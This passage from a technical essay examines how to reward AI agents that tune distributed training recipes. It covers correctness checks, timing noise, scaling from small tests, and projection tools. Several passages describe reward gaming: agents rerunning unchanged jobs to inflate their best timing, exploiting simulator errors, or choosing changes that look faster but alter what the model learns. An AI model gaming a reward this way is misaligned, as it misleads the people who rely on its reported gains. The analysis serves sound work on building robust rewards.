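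The reference matters as much as the tolerance. If a new model's code contains a mistake, a comparison between two layouts that share the code can miss it. Wen and colleagues therefore compare gradients with those from the model's official implementation, running in FP32 on a CPU. They test only the model's first layers, chosen to include every layer type. For each component, such as attention, they compute

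$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

where *g* is the gradient under test and *g*<sub>ref</sub> the reference. The component fails if *s* is more than four times the measured noise. In their runs, recipes with no known defect reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and faulty steps that failed the check reached at least 4.35 times. That is a narrow margin for a reward that would depend on the verdict.

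### Proving that a parallel plan is correct

For one part of the question, a proof is possible. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, compare a model's definition, written as if for a single device, with the plan for running it on many. If *f* is the original computation and *g* the parallel one, their system tries to prove that

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The system writes both computations as algebraic expressions and gives them to an automatic solver. A large model would produce expressions too big to solve, so it divides the model into stages and shrinks the tensors. A mathematical argument shows that a proof for the small tensors also holds for the full-size ones. The plan covers a whole training step, including the backward pass, so a missing exchange of gradients would make the proof fail.

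Lu and colleagues verified plans for models as large as Llama-3-405B and DeepSeek-V3. Verifying the largest took up to 47 hours in the first version of the system and about nine hours in a later one. The solver runs on CPUs, so a laboratory would not need to use the training cluster. But the system works on plans from the nnScaler framework, so other frameworks would have to export their plans in a form it can read.

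The proof treats every value as an exact real number. This avoids false alarms from rounding, but it also treats adding gradients in BF16 and adding them in FP32 as the same computation, so ATTUNE's second example would pass. The proof also assumes that the kernels and communication libraries do what the plan specifies, so it would not have caught ByteDance's faulty kernel.

Verification can be much faster. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports checking Llama-3.1-405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. But the test covered only text generation, not the backward pass or weight updates, where ATTUNE's gate is weakest.

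### Training for longer

The most direct check is to keep training and compare the results. Fan and colleagues ran one of ATTUNE's tuned MiniMax-M2 recipes twice and the public recipe once, for 1,000 steps each. Over the last 100 steps, the tuned recipe's loss differed from the public one's by 0.89% on average. The two tuned runs differed by 0.93%, so the comparison showed no sign of a fault.

At the measured speeds, each 1,000-step run of the tuned recipe used about 240 GPU-hours, compared with 17.58 for one ordinary baseline test. Running 1,000 steps for each of 153,600 attempts would take about 37 million GPU-hours, so a laboratory could do this only for a sample of attempts.

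A long run can reveal faults that build up slowly, but it is weak evidence against faults that leave the loss looking normal. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems that Wen and colleagues found were in runs that had passed their convergence checks, which included 100-step runs on several kinds of text. In one, the loss mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn when to stop. The loss still fell as usual because the rest of each conversation was unaffected.

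### Rewarding time to a target loss

A laboratory could reward the agent for reaching a chosen loss as quickly as possible, as Tian and Yang did with NanoGPT, rather than check learning separately. If dropping tokens makes each step 10% shorter but the model needs 12% more steps, the total time becomes 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 times the original. A time-to-target reward would therefore slightly penalize this recipe, even though a throughput reward would favor it.

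This reward could also penalize faulty weight updates that don't show up in the first loss, as long as they slow learning measurably. It would also allow useful tradeoffs that a strict gate would rule out. For example, a less precise number format might need 2% more steps but make each one 20% shorter, which is worthwhile if the final model is just as good.

However, an attempt would need hundreds or thousands of steps instead of 14. The result would also be noisier, because loss falls slowly late in training. Suppose the loss is falling by 0.01 every 100 steps and chance moves it up or down by 0.01. The run then reaches its target about 100 steps early or late, an error of 10% in a 1,000-step test. An easier target would shorten the test, but the test would then measure only the start of training, when the learning rate is still rising and runs of the same recipe can differ widely.

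The agent could also change the learning method, for example by lowering the learning rate early, which often makes the loss drop quickly but can leave the model worse after a longer run. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two of the models made most of their gains by shortening a padded training schedule. A lab might welcome some of these changes if it wants better training methods, but if it wants an agent that can speed up a fixed job, it would be rewarding a different skill and could not tell from the score which skill had improved.

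MLPerf Training, an industry contest that times how long systems take to reach a quality target, requires entries in its closed division to be mathematically equivalent to a reference implementation, as Wen and colleagues note. A laboratory could likewise freeze the learning settings and use time to target as an occasional check on recipes that already pass the gate. The laboratory would have to compute the loss on fixed text with its own code, because a changed loss mask could otherwise make a recipe look better than it is.

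### The comparison with proof checkers

A timer verifies less than the proof checker it is compared to in the case for speed rewards. Once someone has stated a theorem correctly, a proof checker can verify the whole claim. A tuned recipe has to run faster and still train the same model, and a timer can verify only that it runs faster. TrainVerify can prove an important part of the claim that the model is the same, but the number formats, kernels and data still need tests, which can miss faults.

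## What run-to-run noise does to the reward

The same recipe takes a slightly different time on every run, so any measured speedup has a margin of error. Fan and colleagues ran the public recipes for their four held-out models at least five times each, on different sets of servers. The relative standard deviation of throughput was 0.49% on GLM-4.5, 0.95% on both MiniMax-M2 and Mixtral-8x22B, and 1.29% on Llama-3.1-405B.

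An error of about 1% is trivial when an agent makes a job 2.6 times as fast, but it can be as large as the gains when an agent is looking for the last few percent on a well-tuned job.

### Why identical runs take different times

A GPU keeps adjusting its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in Meta's data centers. When one typical GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the running time varied by 1% to 6.5%, depending on the test. Temperature limits caused 76% of the clock changes.

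Nominally identical GPUs differ even more. Across more than 20,000 of them, the typical time for the same multiplication varied by 1.6% to 14%. *GEM* (2026) explains that manufacturing leaves some chips able to run at higher clock speeds than others. In its measurements, the same GPUs were the slowest and fastest from test to test, so repeating a test on one GPU doesn't average this difference away. *PACER* (2026) notes that earlier studies found little variation over time on a single GPU, but that language models push GPUs to their power limits and switch between high and low power within microseconds.

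A GPU's temperature also depends on its position in the server. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) traces uneven temperatures to airflow and power delivery. It also finds that larger microbatches sometimes fail to speed up training because they cause bursts of communication and heat. A test that ends before the GPUs warm up could overstate the speed of such a recipe. One hot GPU can also slow the cooler ones in its server, which have to wait for it. *Lit Silicon* (2025) reports gains of up to 6% from managing power to account for this.

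Networks also add variation. Golden and colleagues found that large data exchanges within one server took almost the same time on every repetition, while the slowest exchanges between servers took up to ten times as long as the average. Congestion is a plausible cause.

The choice of servers can therefore affect the measured speed. *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way to send data between GPUs and found differences of 1–5% between sets of servers. Comparing runs on different servers could have hidden one of the paper's main results, a speedup of up to 3.5%, or produced a false one. A single slow GPU can have a larger effect, the size of which depends on the recipe. In one test by Golden and colleagues, putting a GPU with a reduced clock speed in the best pipeline stage instead of the worst reduced the slowdown on the slower steps by up to 11.5 percentage points.

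Other jobs running on the same machine can ruin a timing measurement. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. When they reran unchanged programs on machines also running the training, the programs' speed rankings against human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average, so they moved the timing to a separate cluster.

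Warm-up is the easiest source of noise to remove. The first repetitions of a kernel include compilation, automatic tuning and memory allocation, so *rl-triton* (2026) runs 20 repetitions before it starts timing.

### ATTUNE's noise band

ATTUNE counts a gain only if it exceeds a noise band of 3%, or three times the relative standard deviation if that is larger. For Llama-3.1-405B, the band was 3.88%. The other three held-out models had deviations below 1%, so the 3% minimum applied.

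A candidate that falls inside the band counts as a tie with the best recipe so far, and ATTUNE does not run it again. On Mixtral-8x22B, no candidate fell outside the band, so ATTUNE kept the public recipe. A recipe that was really 2% faster would usually have counted as a tie too. METR used a similar rule for single kernels. It reported how many were more than 2% faster, because a lower threshold might have captured noise.

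The band does not cover some changes in speed, such as the 1.8% drop in Mixtral's public recipe, which averaged 1,092 tokens per second per GPU before tuning and 1,072 in the final measurements. Fan and colleagues keep this drop from distorting their reported gains by rerunning the baseline and the tuned recipes at the end, in one random order. But during the search, the agent still compares new candidates with the figure from before tuning.

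Fan and colleagues also estimate the noise from the baseline alone, but a faster program can be noisier. In one case from *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for program optimization, repeated timings of the original program varied by 3.5%, while those of a much faster optimized version varied by 34%. A tuned training job is unlikely to vary that much, since its steps still take seconds, but it would be sensible to measure the noise of the winning recipe as well.

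### The luckiest of 30 equal recipes

Suppose an agent times 30 recipes once each. All are exactly as fast as the baseline, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1%. The highest of 30 such readings lies about 2.04 standard deviations above the average, so the apparent winner looks about 2% faster. The chance that at least one recipe looks more than 3% faster is

$$1 - 0.99865^{30} \approx 4\%$$

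if the baseline's speed is known exactly. A 3% band therefore works well for a search of this length, while a 1% band would almost always let a false winner through.

If the reward in reinforcement learning is the agent's own best reading, timing an unchanged recipe five times earns an average gain of 1.2%, and timing it 20 times earns 1.9%. Training would then encourage the agent to keep rerunning its job, as both models did in Epoch's experiment. The environment can prevent this by timing the submitted recipe again and basing the reward only on the new result.

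### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, which can make noise look as important as a large speedup. The table compares a group of eight equally fast recipes with a group in which half the recipes are really twice as fast as the rest.

| Measured speeds in the group | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.99x, four at 1.01x (noise only) | ±0.01 | ±1 |
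| Four at 1x, four at 2x (real difference) | ±0.5 | ±1 |

With the division, the agent learns as strongly from 1% noise as from a twofold speedup. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because its attempts become more alike and noise accounts for more of the differences between them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the general result that the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards.

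Removing the division is simple, and Chambon and colleagues did so partly to limit the influence of any single timing fluctuation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the change on ordinary writing tasks scored by a noisy learned judge and found that it improved the results. But without the division, a real gain of 2% produces only a small update. A compromise is to divide by the spread of a whole batch of different tasks. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that groups with only tiny differences then keep small advantages.

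### How many runs a small gain needs

Averaging several runs reduces the error, but slowly. If the baseline and the candidate each run *n* times with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/*n*). For a gain of δ to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table shows the result for σ = 1%, with the cost on the MiniMax-M2 job at 17.58 GPU-hours per run.

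| Real gain | Runs of each recipe | GPU-hours for both |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 70 |
| 1% | 8 | 281 |
| 0.5% | 32 | 1,125 |

These numbers are optimistic. Even with 32 runs of each recipe, the measured difference for a real gain of 0.5% would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting that gain 80% of the time would take about 65 runs of each.

The runs also have to be independent. Timing more steps within one run reduces the effect of step-to-step variation, but not the effect of a slow GPU that is present for the whole run.

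### What the remedies give up

Medians protect against a few unusually slow readings. *CUDA-L1* (2025), one of the early projects that trained a model on kernel speed, gave each candidate its own GPU for 30 minutes, alternating it with the original code in random order. The system split the results into seven groups, averaged each group and took the median of the averages. It also rounded every speedup toward 1. A kernel runs tens of thousands of times or more in half an hour, but the MiniMax-M2 job would complete only about 50 steps.

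A median can also make a recipe that stalls regularly look faster than it is. If nine steps take 20 seconds and the tenth takes 30, the median is 20 seconds, but the job averages 21 seconds per step. ATTUNE avoids this by dividing total tokens by total time.

Interleaving baseline and candidate runs removes differences that affect both. He and colleagues never compare runs from different sets of servers. They run all versions one after another on the same servers, change the order each time, and repeat the whole block three times. If ρ is the correlation between the two runs in a pair, the number of pairs needed is

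$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

If the noise in paired runs has a correlation of 0.9, detecting a 0.5% gain takes four pairs instead of 32. But pairing helps only if the two runs share their noise. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, used AI agents to speed up three kernels on a new chip and submitted the old and new versions one second apart. On that shared system, the two readings were uncorrelated, so pairing gained nothing.

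Timing all eight recipes in a group on the same servers could provide much of the benefit of interleaving without extra baseline runs, because subtracting the group's average to compute the advantage would cancel most of the servers' effect. The recipes would have to take turns, though, so the measurements would take eight times as long as running them in parallel. Scores from different weeks would still not be comparable. Chambon and colleagues had this problem even on their separate timing cluster, and discarded attempts more than 30 training updates old.

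Another remedy is to round the reward so that small timing differences usually disappear. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write scripts that tell a compiler how to optimize a GPU kernel. They take the median of five timings and compute

$$u = \frac{\log(L_0/L)}{\log(L_0/a)}, \qquad Q(u) = q\left\lfloor \frac{u}{q} \right\rfloor$$

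where *L* is the new kernel's running time, *L*₀ the time with the compiler's default settings and *a* a faster reference time. A kernel as slow as the default scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. The second formula rounds the score down to a multiple of *q*, a step size that depends on the measured noise. To measure that noise, Tang and colleagues time identical scripts in three separate runs.

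Rounding removes most small differences between kernels and enlarges those that cross a boundary. Suppose the default takes 100 microseconds, the reference takes 50 and *q* is 0.1. Kernels that take 69 and 70 microseconds both score 0.5, so the agent learns nothing from the difference, but a kernel that takes 71 scores 0.4.

In the example, one step of the score corresponds to a speed difference of about 7%. With 1% noise, the fastest and slowest of eight readings differ by about 2.8% on average, so about 41% of groups of equally fast kernels would still have readings on both sides of a score boundary. Tang and colleagues skip groups in which every reward is the same. In the other groups, they divide each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight kernels scores a single step above the rest, its advantage is 2.47 and the others get −0.35. As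 *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* points out, these are the same advantages as for one complete success among seven failures.

Even so, the share of attempts that improved a given script by more than the noise band rose from 68.6% before reinforcement learning to 87.1% after it. This comparison does not show how much the rounding contributed.

Thresholds have the same boundary problem. With 1% noise, a recipe that is really 4% faster has a 16% chance of passing a 5% milestone. An error in the baseline affects every recipe compared with it. When *Accelerate Bench* recalculated its scores with all baseline times 1% longer, 50 correct submissions that had earned nothing received a reward. Caps guard against wildly wrong timings but not against errors of 1%.

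The last option is to replace measured time with a deterministic calculation, such as a cost model or a simulator that counts clock cycles. This removes the noise but introduces errors that repetition cannot average away. In Chun's project, the compiler's schedule did not predict small gains on the real chip. *OptiML* (2026), a system for optimizing kernels, uses hardware counters as part of its score and warns that they can improve while the kernel gets slower. For whole training jobs, PRISM predicts how long the slower steps take to within 5.4%. Some of that error may cancel when comparing two similar recipes, but the predictions are still a poor basis for rewarding a 1% gain.

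### When noise matters

Noise matters more when the agent's recipes are closer in true speed. If their true speeds have a standard deviation of 10%, timing noise of 1% accounts for only 1% of the variance in the rewards. If the true speeds have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the same noise accounts for four-fifths of the variance.

Early training on poorly tuned jobs would be in the first situation. ATTUNE's three recipes for MiniMax-M2 were between 150% and 172% faster than the public one, and a single timing is enough to detect gains that large. Repeating each measurement would waste GPU time that the agent could use to practice on more jobs.

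In a well-tuned job, however, much of the remaining gain may come from small changes. Six changes that each add 2% make a job 12.6% faster, but a search that tests them one at a time against a 3% band would reject most of them. In Chun's project, the agents at first accepted only changes that gained at least 3%, and most single changes fell short. On one kernel, single changes typically gained 1.5–3%. Chun later switched to a test with up to 11 pairs of runs, which could accept gains as small as 0.5%, and let the accepted changes accumulate. On the final scoring system, the kernels went from 7.5 to 9.3 times the baseline speed, although some of that improvement came from larger redesigns.

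Eleven pairs of runs on the MiniMax-M2 job would take 387 GPU-hours, nearly twice as much as a whole ATTUNE campaign. That is still worthwhile before a very large training run, since a 2% gain on a run the size of Beam's pretraining would save about 63,000 GPU-hours. But testing each of 153,600 training attempts this way would take 59 million GPU-hours.

However, reinforcement learning can average over many attempts, so it doesn't have to settle every comparison. Suppose a habit makes recipes 0.5% faster and appears in half of the agent's attempts. If the only other effect on the scores were 1% timing noise, the habit's measured benefit would be about two standard errors after 64 attempts, each timed once. If the agent's other choices also made the recipes vary by 10%, reaching that level would take about 6,500 attempts. Given enough attempts, training could therefore teach the agent small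 improvements that help on many jobs. For a 0.5% improvement that works on only one job, there would be far fewer attempts to average over, so a search with repeated timings is a better way to find it.

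## Whether gains found on a few GPUs hold on thousands

Repeated timings can show that a recipe is 1% faster on the GPUs that ran it, but not that it would be faster on a larger cluster. The timings used as rewards have to come from small jobs because large ones use too much compute. A five-minute test uses 0.7 GPU-hours on 8 GPUs and about 680 on 8,192. The agent would therefore practice on one or a few servers, while a laboratory saves the most money on jobs with thousands of GPUs.

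### From one kernel to a whole step

The smallest test times a single kernel. If the kernel takes up a share *f* of the step and becomes *s* times as fast, the new step time, as a fraction of the old one, is

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 10% of a step shortens the step by 5%, and even an infinitely fast version would shorten it by only 10%. The kernel's share of the step depends on how many GPUs the job uses. If a 10-second step grows to 12.5 seconds on a larger cluster because the GPUs wait longer for each other, the same one-second kernel takes 8% of the step, and doubling its speed saves 4%.

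The formula assumes that nothing else runs at the same time, but communication often does and competes for the GPU's processing units. NVIDIA's B200 has 148 of these units, and NVIDIA's standard communication library needs 32 of them to make full use of the links between GPUs. In a test by He and colleagues, eight B200s replayed the matrix multiplications of a real training job while also gathering data from each other. With the library's older method, the multiplications took 32.9% longer at the median. The slowdown was 6.2% with a newer method that occupies fewer processing units and 3.9% with separate copying hardware.

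Whether a kernel's speed in an isolated test carries over to training can thus depend on a communication setting that the test leaves out. The slowdown also depended on which phase of the exchange the multiplication overlapped, and He and colleagues conclude that even these measurements are not enough to predict the effect on a full step. In complete jobs that split the weights across GPUs, the copying hardware brought only small gains and slowed some jobs, because the host computer takes longer to start each transfer with it.

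Isolated tests can also undervalue good code. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for code that combines computation and communication. For one layer of DeepSeek-V3 on two GPUs, the resulting code took about 1.0 millisecond to send tokens to their experts, while DeepEP, a library written by specialists, took 0.47. But the whole layer took 7.38 milliseconds, compared with 8.42 with DeepEP, partly because the GPU processed tokens that did not have to move while the others were being sent. A reward based on the transfer alone would have favored DeepEP. The comparison somewhat overstates the new code's advantage, since more than half of the saving came from a faster conversion to 8-bit numbers, and DeepEP ran without the overlap it supports.

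Kernels can also interfere with each other. Oliaro and colleagues found that 37% of the agents' best whole-layer kernels stopped working correctly when the agents' kernels for the operations inside those layers were also active.

### What changes as the cluster grows

Pipeline idle time depends on how the laboratory uses the extra GPUs. The 11% bubble for 8 stages and 64 microbatches grows to 88% if the laboratory runs eight times as many copies of the model on the same total batch, because each pipeline then gets only 8 microbatches. The number of stages that was best on the small job would probably be a poor choice on the large one. This problem did not arise with NVIDIA's 530-billion-parameter model because its batch grew with the number of GPUs, but a tuner that must keep the batch fixed cannot scale it this way.

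The speed ranking of communication methods can reverse as GPUs are added. In tests by He and colleagues, gathering one kilobyte from each GPU on a single server took 12–18 microseconds with methods that use the GPUs' processing units and 25–29 with the copying hardware. On 72 GPUs, the older processing-unit method took 118 microseconds and the copying hardware took 52. The older method passes data around a ring, so its delay grows with every GPU added. An agent that tested only one server would have ranked these two methods wrongly for 72 GPUs, although such delays matter less for the much larger messages that training mostly sends.

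A training step in which all GPUs must exchange gradients has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose one GPU in 1,000 runs 20% slow. A job on 8 GPUs has a 0.8% chance of including such a GPU, and a job on 6,144 has a 99.8% chance. An agent that practices on one server would rarely encounter this problem, which would affect almost every job on the large cluster. Ordinary variation adds a smaller delay. If the GPUs' step times have a standard deviation of 1%, the slowest of 8 takes on average 1.4% longer than the mean, and the slowest of 10,000 takes 3.9% longer.

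The location of a job's servers within the cluster also matters more at larger scale. Roitman estimates that scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion. A test on one server would not show this slowdown because it sends no traffic between servers.

Despite these effects, published figures show no simple decline in MFU as clusters grow. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes a system for training mixture-of-experts models, reports an average MFU of 32.9% on clusters of 128 to 12,288 GPUs and no loss of performance at the largest size. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), 608 production jobs on 8 to 5,888 H100s averaged 25.1%, with a spread of 10.9 percentage points. Beam reached 21% on 6,144 GPUs.

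These sources differ too much in models, hardware and counting methods to isolate the effect of cluster size. The figures show that efficient recipes exist for very large clusters, but not whether the best recipe on 8 GPUs is one of them.

For a reward, the ranking of recipes matters more than their absolute speed, and the evidence on whether rankings hold at larger scale is mixed. BaGuaLu-2 beat both rivals at every size from 128 to 12,288 GPUs, so testing on the smallest cluster would have been enough to identify the fastest system. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) compared methods of splitting long texts across GPUs and found that all of them performed about equally well on 16 GPUs. On larger clusters, one older method fell behind because its computation became less efficient, and another did even worse because some GPUs got much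 more work than others. An agent rewarded for speed on 16 GPUs would have had almost no reason to prefer the method that scales best.

### When the bottleneck moves

Whether a change helps can depend on the rest of the recipe, even on the same cluster. On GLM-4.5, for example, keeping expert traffic inside each server, as ATTUNE did, helped only after other changes had made the step faster.

As a simplified example, suppose 6 seconds of expert traffic between servers runs alongside 10 seconds of other work in each step. Cutting the traffic to 2 seconds leaves the step at 10 seconds. If the other work then falls to 4 seconds, the step takes 4 seconds with the reduced traffic, compared with 6 seconds with the original traffic. A change in cluster size can have the same effect because it alters both the work per GPU and the communication time.

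Fan and colleagues instruct ATTUNE's agent to retest successful settings once the layout has stopped changing, because the settings' gains often do not carry over. They also do not guarantee that a finished recipe will work well on another cluster or with other software.

The best layout also depends on the training framework. The Llama job that Ding and colleagues tuned ran fastest on TorchTitan with four copies of the model and no tensor parallelism. On Megatron-LM, it ran fastest with a single copy and four-way tensor parallelism, which is why TorchTitan's settings worked so badly there.

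A larger job does not necessarily spend a greater share of its time on communication. Ding and colleagues fed recordings of real runs into a simulator to estimate the effect of better networks. Doubling the number of GPUs that share fast links would have shortened the steps of two small training jobs by 54% and 47%. For jobs on 128 and 256 GPUs, the estimated improvements were below 4%, because computation took up most of the step. These jobs trained different models, so an agent has to measure each job to find its bottleneck and cannot infer it from the number of GPUs.

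### Writing code for several GPUs

Tuning a large job may also require new communication code, and models are much less reliable at writing this than at writing kernels for one GPU. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) contains 87 tasks, taken mostly from real software. Each task starts with PyTorch code that calls NVIDIA's communication library, and the model must write a kernel that moves data directly between the GPUs in a server.

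GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, wrote correct code for 28 tasks on the first attempt, and 22 of its kernels were faster than the original. With three attempts per task, the totals rose to 36 correct and 27 faster. Gemini 3 Pro went from 24 correct solutions to 35 when it could compile, test and revise its code, but it stopped improving after about 20 rounds. The stronger models' remaining failures were mostly programs that compiled but returned wrong results or hung because they did not coordinate the GPUs properly.

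Even a successful kernel could run far slower than the hardware allows. On one task, which multiplies matrices and gathers the results from all the GPUs, a generated kernel cut the time from 320.6 microseconds to 87.9, but the theoretical minimum for the hardware was about 5.

*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 101 communication tasks, some of which span several servers. It counted a solution as competitive if it was correct and ran at least 95% as fast as an expert's code. The table also shows how two cheaper models did when they could revise their code until their cost roughly matched that of one round with GPT-5.5.

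| Model | Correct, one round | Competitive, one round | Correct, equal budget | Competitive, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 30.7% | 57.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 25.7% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7% | 20.8% | 61.4% | 37.6% |

Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The tested models also had no special training for the tasks, whereas CUDA Agent was trained extensively on single-GPU kernels. The results are somewhat encouraging for reinforcement learning, because the models succeed often enough to give it something to reinforce, and feedback clearly helps them.

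Search can already produce useful code for a few GPUs. Varadharajan and colleagues tested CUCo on four workloads with two to four GPUs. Its code ran up to 1.57 times as fast as versions in which the CPU starts each transfer, and the search cost at most $11 per workload in model fees. But no program in these experiments ran on thousands of GPUs, and both benchmarks time each program outside the job that would use it.

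### Projecting a large job from a small test

A laboratory could avoid large test runs by measuring part of a job and calculating the rest. Raina, Razaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, describe Primus Projection, a tool from AMD that predicts a large job's throughput from a test on one to eight GPUs. It works in three steps:

1. Shrink the recipe until it fits on the test GPUs. The tool removes pipeline stages first, then reduces expert parallelism, and reduces tensor parallelism only if it has to.
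2. Run one layer of each type and time its forward and backward passes.
3. Calculate the full step by simulating the pipeline schedule and adding the missing communication, using the speeds of the real cluster's links.

For example, a recipe with four pipeline stages and experts spread over eight GPUs needs 32 GPUs. Removing the pipeline stages reduces the test to eight GPUs, and then removing expert parallelism reduces it to one. The tool also cuts the number of experts in proportion, so the remaining GPU has as much work as before.

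The order reflects how accurately the tool can restore each part. Once it knows how long each layer takes, it can work out the pipeline's idle time from the schedule. Tensor parallelism is harder to restore because it changes the size of the matrices each GPU multiplies, and GPUs do not handle all sizes equally well. The predicted step time is

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{pipeline}} + T_{\text{exposed}} + T_{\text{optimizer}}$$

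where *T*<sub>exposed</sub> is the part of the weight and gradient exchange that does not overlap with computation. The pipeline term includes the communication inside the layers and between the stages.

The projections were within about 10% of the measured throughput on jobs with 32 or 64 GPUs. For Mixtral-8x22B on 32 GPUs, the error was 6.1% when the test used one GPU and 1.6% when it used eight. Raina and colleagues also checked two much larger jobs. For DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs, the tool predicted 2,808 tokens per second per GPU, 4.7% below the measured 2,946. For Qwen3-235B on 256 GPUs, the error was 1.9%.

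An error of 10% does not change a ranking if it affects every recipe equally. To test the tool's rankings, Raina and colleagues measured the speed of seven to nine recipes for each of three models. For each model, the recipe with the highest predicted speed was the fastest. On one model, the tool put three of 36 pairs in the wrong order, but the recipes in those pairs were within about 9% of each other in speed.

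The projection is accurate enough to find large improvements, but not to reward an agent for a 3% gain. The ratio between predicted and measured speed varied from recipe to recipe, with a relative standard deviation of 2.4% to 11.3% depending on the model. Repeating the projection would not remove this error. The ranking tests also stopped at 64 GPUs. The checks on 256 and 1,024 GPUs each covered only one recipe, so they do not show that the tool can rank recipes at those sizes.

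The larger checks were also favorable cases for the tool, because the heaviest communication in both recipes, the exchange of tokens between experts, stayed inside a server, so the eight-GPU test could measure it directly. The tool does not model congestion, which would matter more for recipes that send this traffic between servers.

Projection could save a lot of GPU time. One projection takes about 25 GPU-minutes, so 153,600 of them would take 64,000 GPU-hours, while timing the MiniMax-M2 job that many times would take 2.7 million. Checking 1% of the attempts with real runs of 16.5 minutes each on 1,024 GPUs would add about 430,000 GPU-hours.

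Raina and colleagues have already used the projections to guide a language-model agent, though not to train it. In about half an hour on one server, the agent found a recipe for Mixtral-8x22B that ran 27% faster on 32 GPUs than AMD's published one. The tool had overestimated the new recipe's speed by about a tenth. A projection reward needs a correctness gate as much as a measured reward does, because some of the agent's gains came from changes that affect what the model learns. The agent sped up Mixtral partly by replacing the published recipe's 16-bit format with an 8-bit one, which ATTUNE's correctness gate would have rejected. On DeepSeek-V3, it raised the predicted throughput from 1,869 to 2,808 by increasing the batch size.

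### What an agent could exploit in a simulator

A simulator could remove the need for GPUs, but it also gives the agent more errors to exploit. When Raina and colleagues replaced measured layer times with simulated ones, the agent's best recipe for Mixtral was only 2.3% faster than the baseline, compared with 39.5% when it used measured times. Both gains are projections, but they suggest that searching with the simulator led to worse recipes.

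Calculon, another simulator, predicts speed from hardware specifications. Its average error on Llama-3.1-70B was 28.9%, compared with 6.6% for Primus Projection. Lumos had an average error of 3.3% on up to 512 H100s, but it replays recordings of real runs, which someone has to make first. SimAI estimates the step time of a parallel layout without running it. Fan and colleagues point out that such tools cover little beyond the layout, so a reward based on them would miss gains from many of the settings that helped ATTUNE.

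The simulator Calculon overestimated the speed of Llama in 8-bit format and underestimated it in 16-bit format, so it predicted a 2.9x speedup from using 8-bit when the real speedup was 1.5x. An agent rewarded on these predictions might learn to switch to 8-bit numbers even where the true speedup was too small to justify the risk to the model.

Primus Projection runs its tests with tokens spread evenly among the experts, although real training loads some GPUs more than others. When Raina and colleagues tested loads of up to four times the average on the busiest expert GPU, the projections were off by as much as 53–71%. Correcting for the busiest GPU reduced the error to less than 10%. An agent rewarded on the uncorrected projections would have no reason to avoid a recipe that works badly with uneven loads. It might also learn to send too much traffic between servers, because congestion does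 not lower its score.

The laboratory would therefore have to keep running some of the agent's preferred recipes on the real cluster and correct the simulator's errors. Checking a random sample of all attempts would be less efficient, because the errors that matter most are in the recipes the agent has learned to prefer.

### Failures, restarts and goodput

A short test also misses most failures. If the interruption rate is proportional to the number of GPUs, Beam's rate of one interruption every five hours on 6,144 GPUs means that a 64-GPU job would be interrupted about once every 20 days. Even on all 6,144 GPUs, a five-minute test would have less than a 2% chance of being interrupted.

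Goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that count toward the final model, falls when a job restarts, waits for replacement hardware or repeats steps done since the last saved copy. Beam's goodput was 77.0%. *MoFa* (2025), which predicts the performance of training jobs, estimated that a job training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 GPUs would spend about 99.4% of its time on effective training. The jobs and definitions differ, but the gap is a reason to measure interruptions rather than rely on a prediction.

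Restarts can also slow the steps themselves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, MFU was 21% in steady running but 18% averaged over all executed steps, because the job needed time to warm up after each restart. A test that discards the warm-up steps measures only the higher figure.

A reward for throughput can favor a recipe that makes the whole run longer. Beam's pretraining took about 526 hours, of which 405 went into useful steps. A recipe that ran these steps 5% faster would save about 19 hours. If it also added 20 minutes of compilation to each of the 103 restarts, that would add about 34 hours, making the run about 15 hours longer.

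The best interval between saved copies also changes with the size of the cluster. Let δ be the time it takes to save a copy, τ the time between copies, and *M* the average time between failures. A failure loses half an interval on average, so the share of time lost to saving and repeated work is roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The fraction of time lost is smallest at τ = √(2δ*M*). If saving takes one minute, the best interval is about four hours on the 64-GPU job and 25 minutes on Beam's cluster. If the job on Beam's cluster saved only every four hours, it would lose more than a third of its time. An agent rewarded for short-term speed on either job would learn to save as rarely as possible.

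A laboratory could measure recovery time in a small test by shutting down a server on purpose. It could then estimate goodput from the recovery time and the failure rate in old logs. Throughput multiplied by this estimate would be a better reward than throughput alone, but the estimate would still miss faults that appear only on the full cluster.

### A recipe and the skill of finding one

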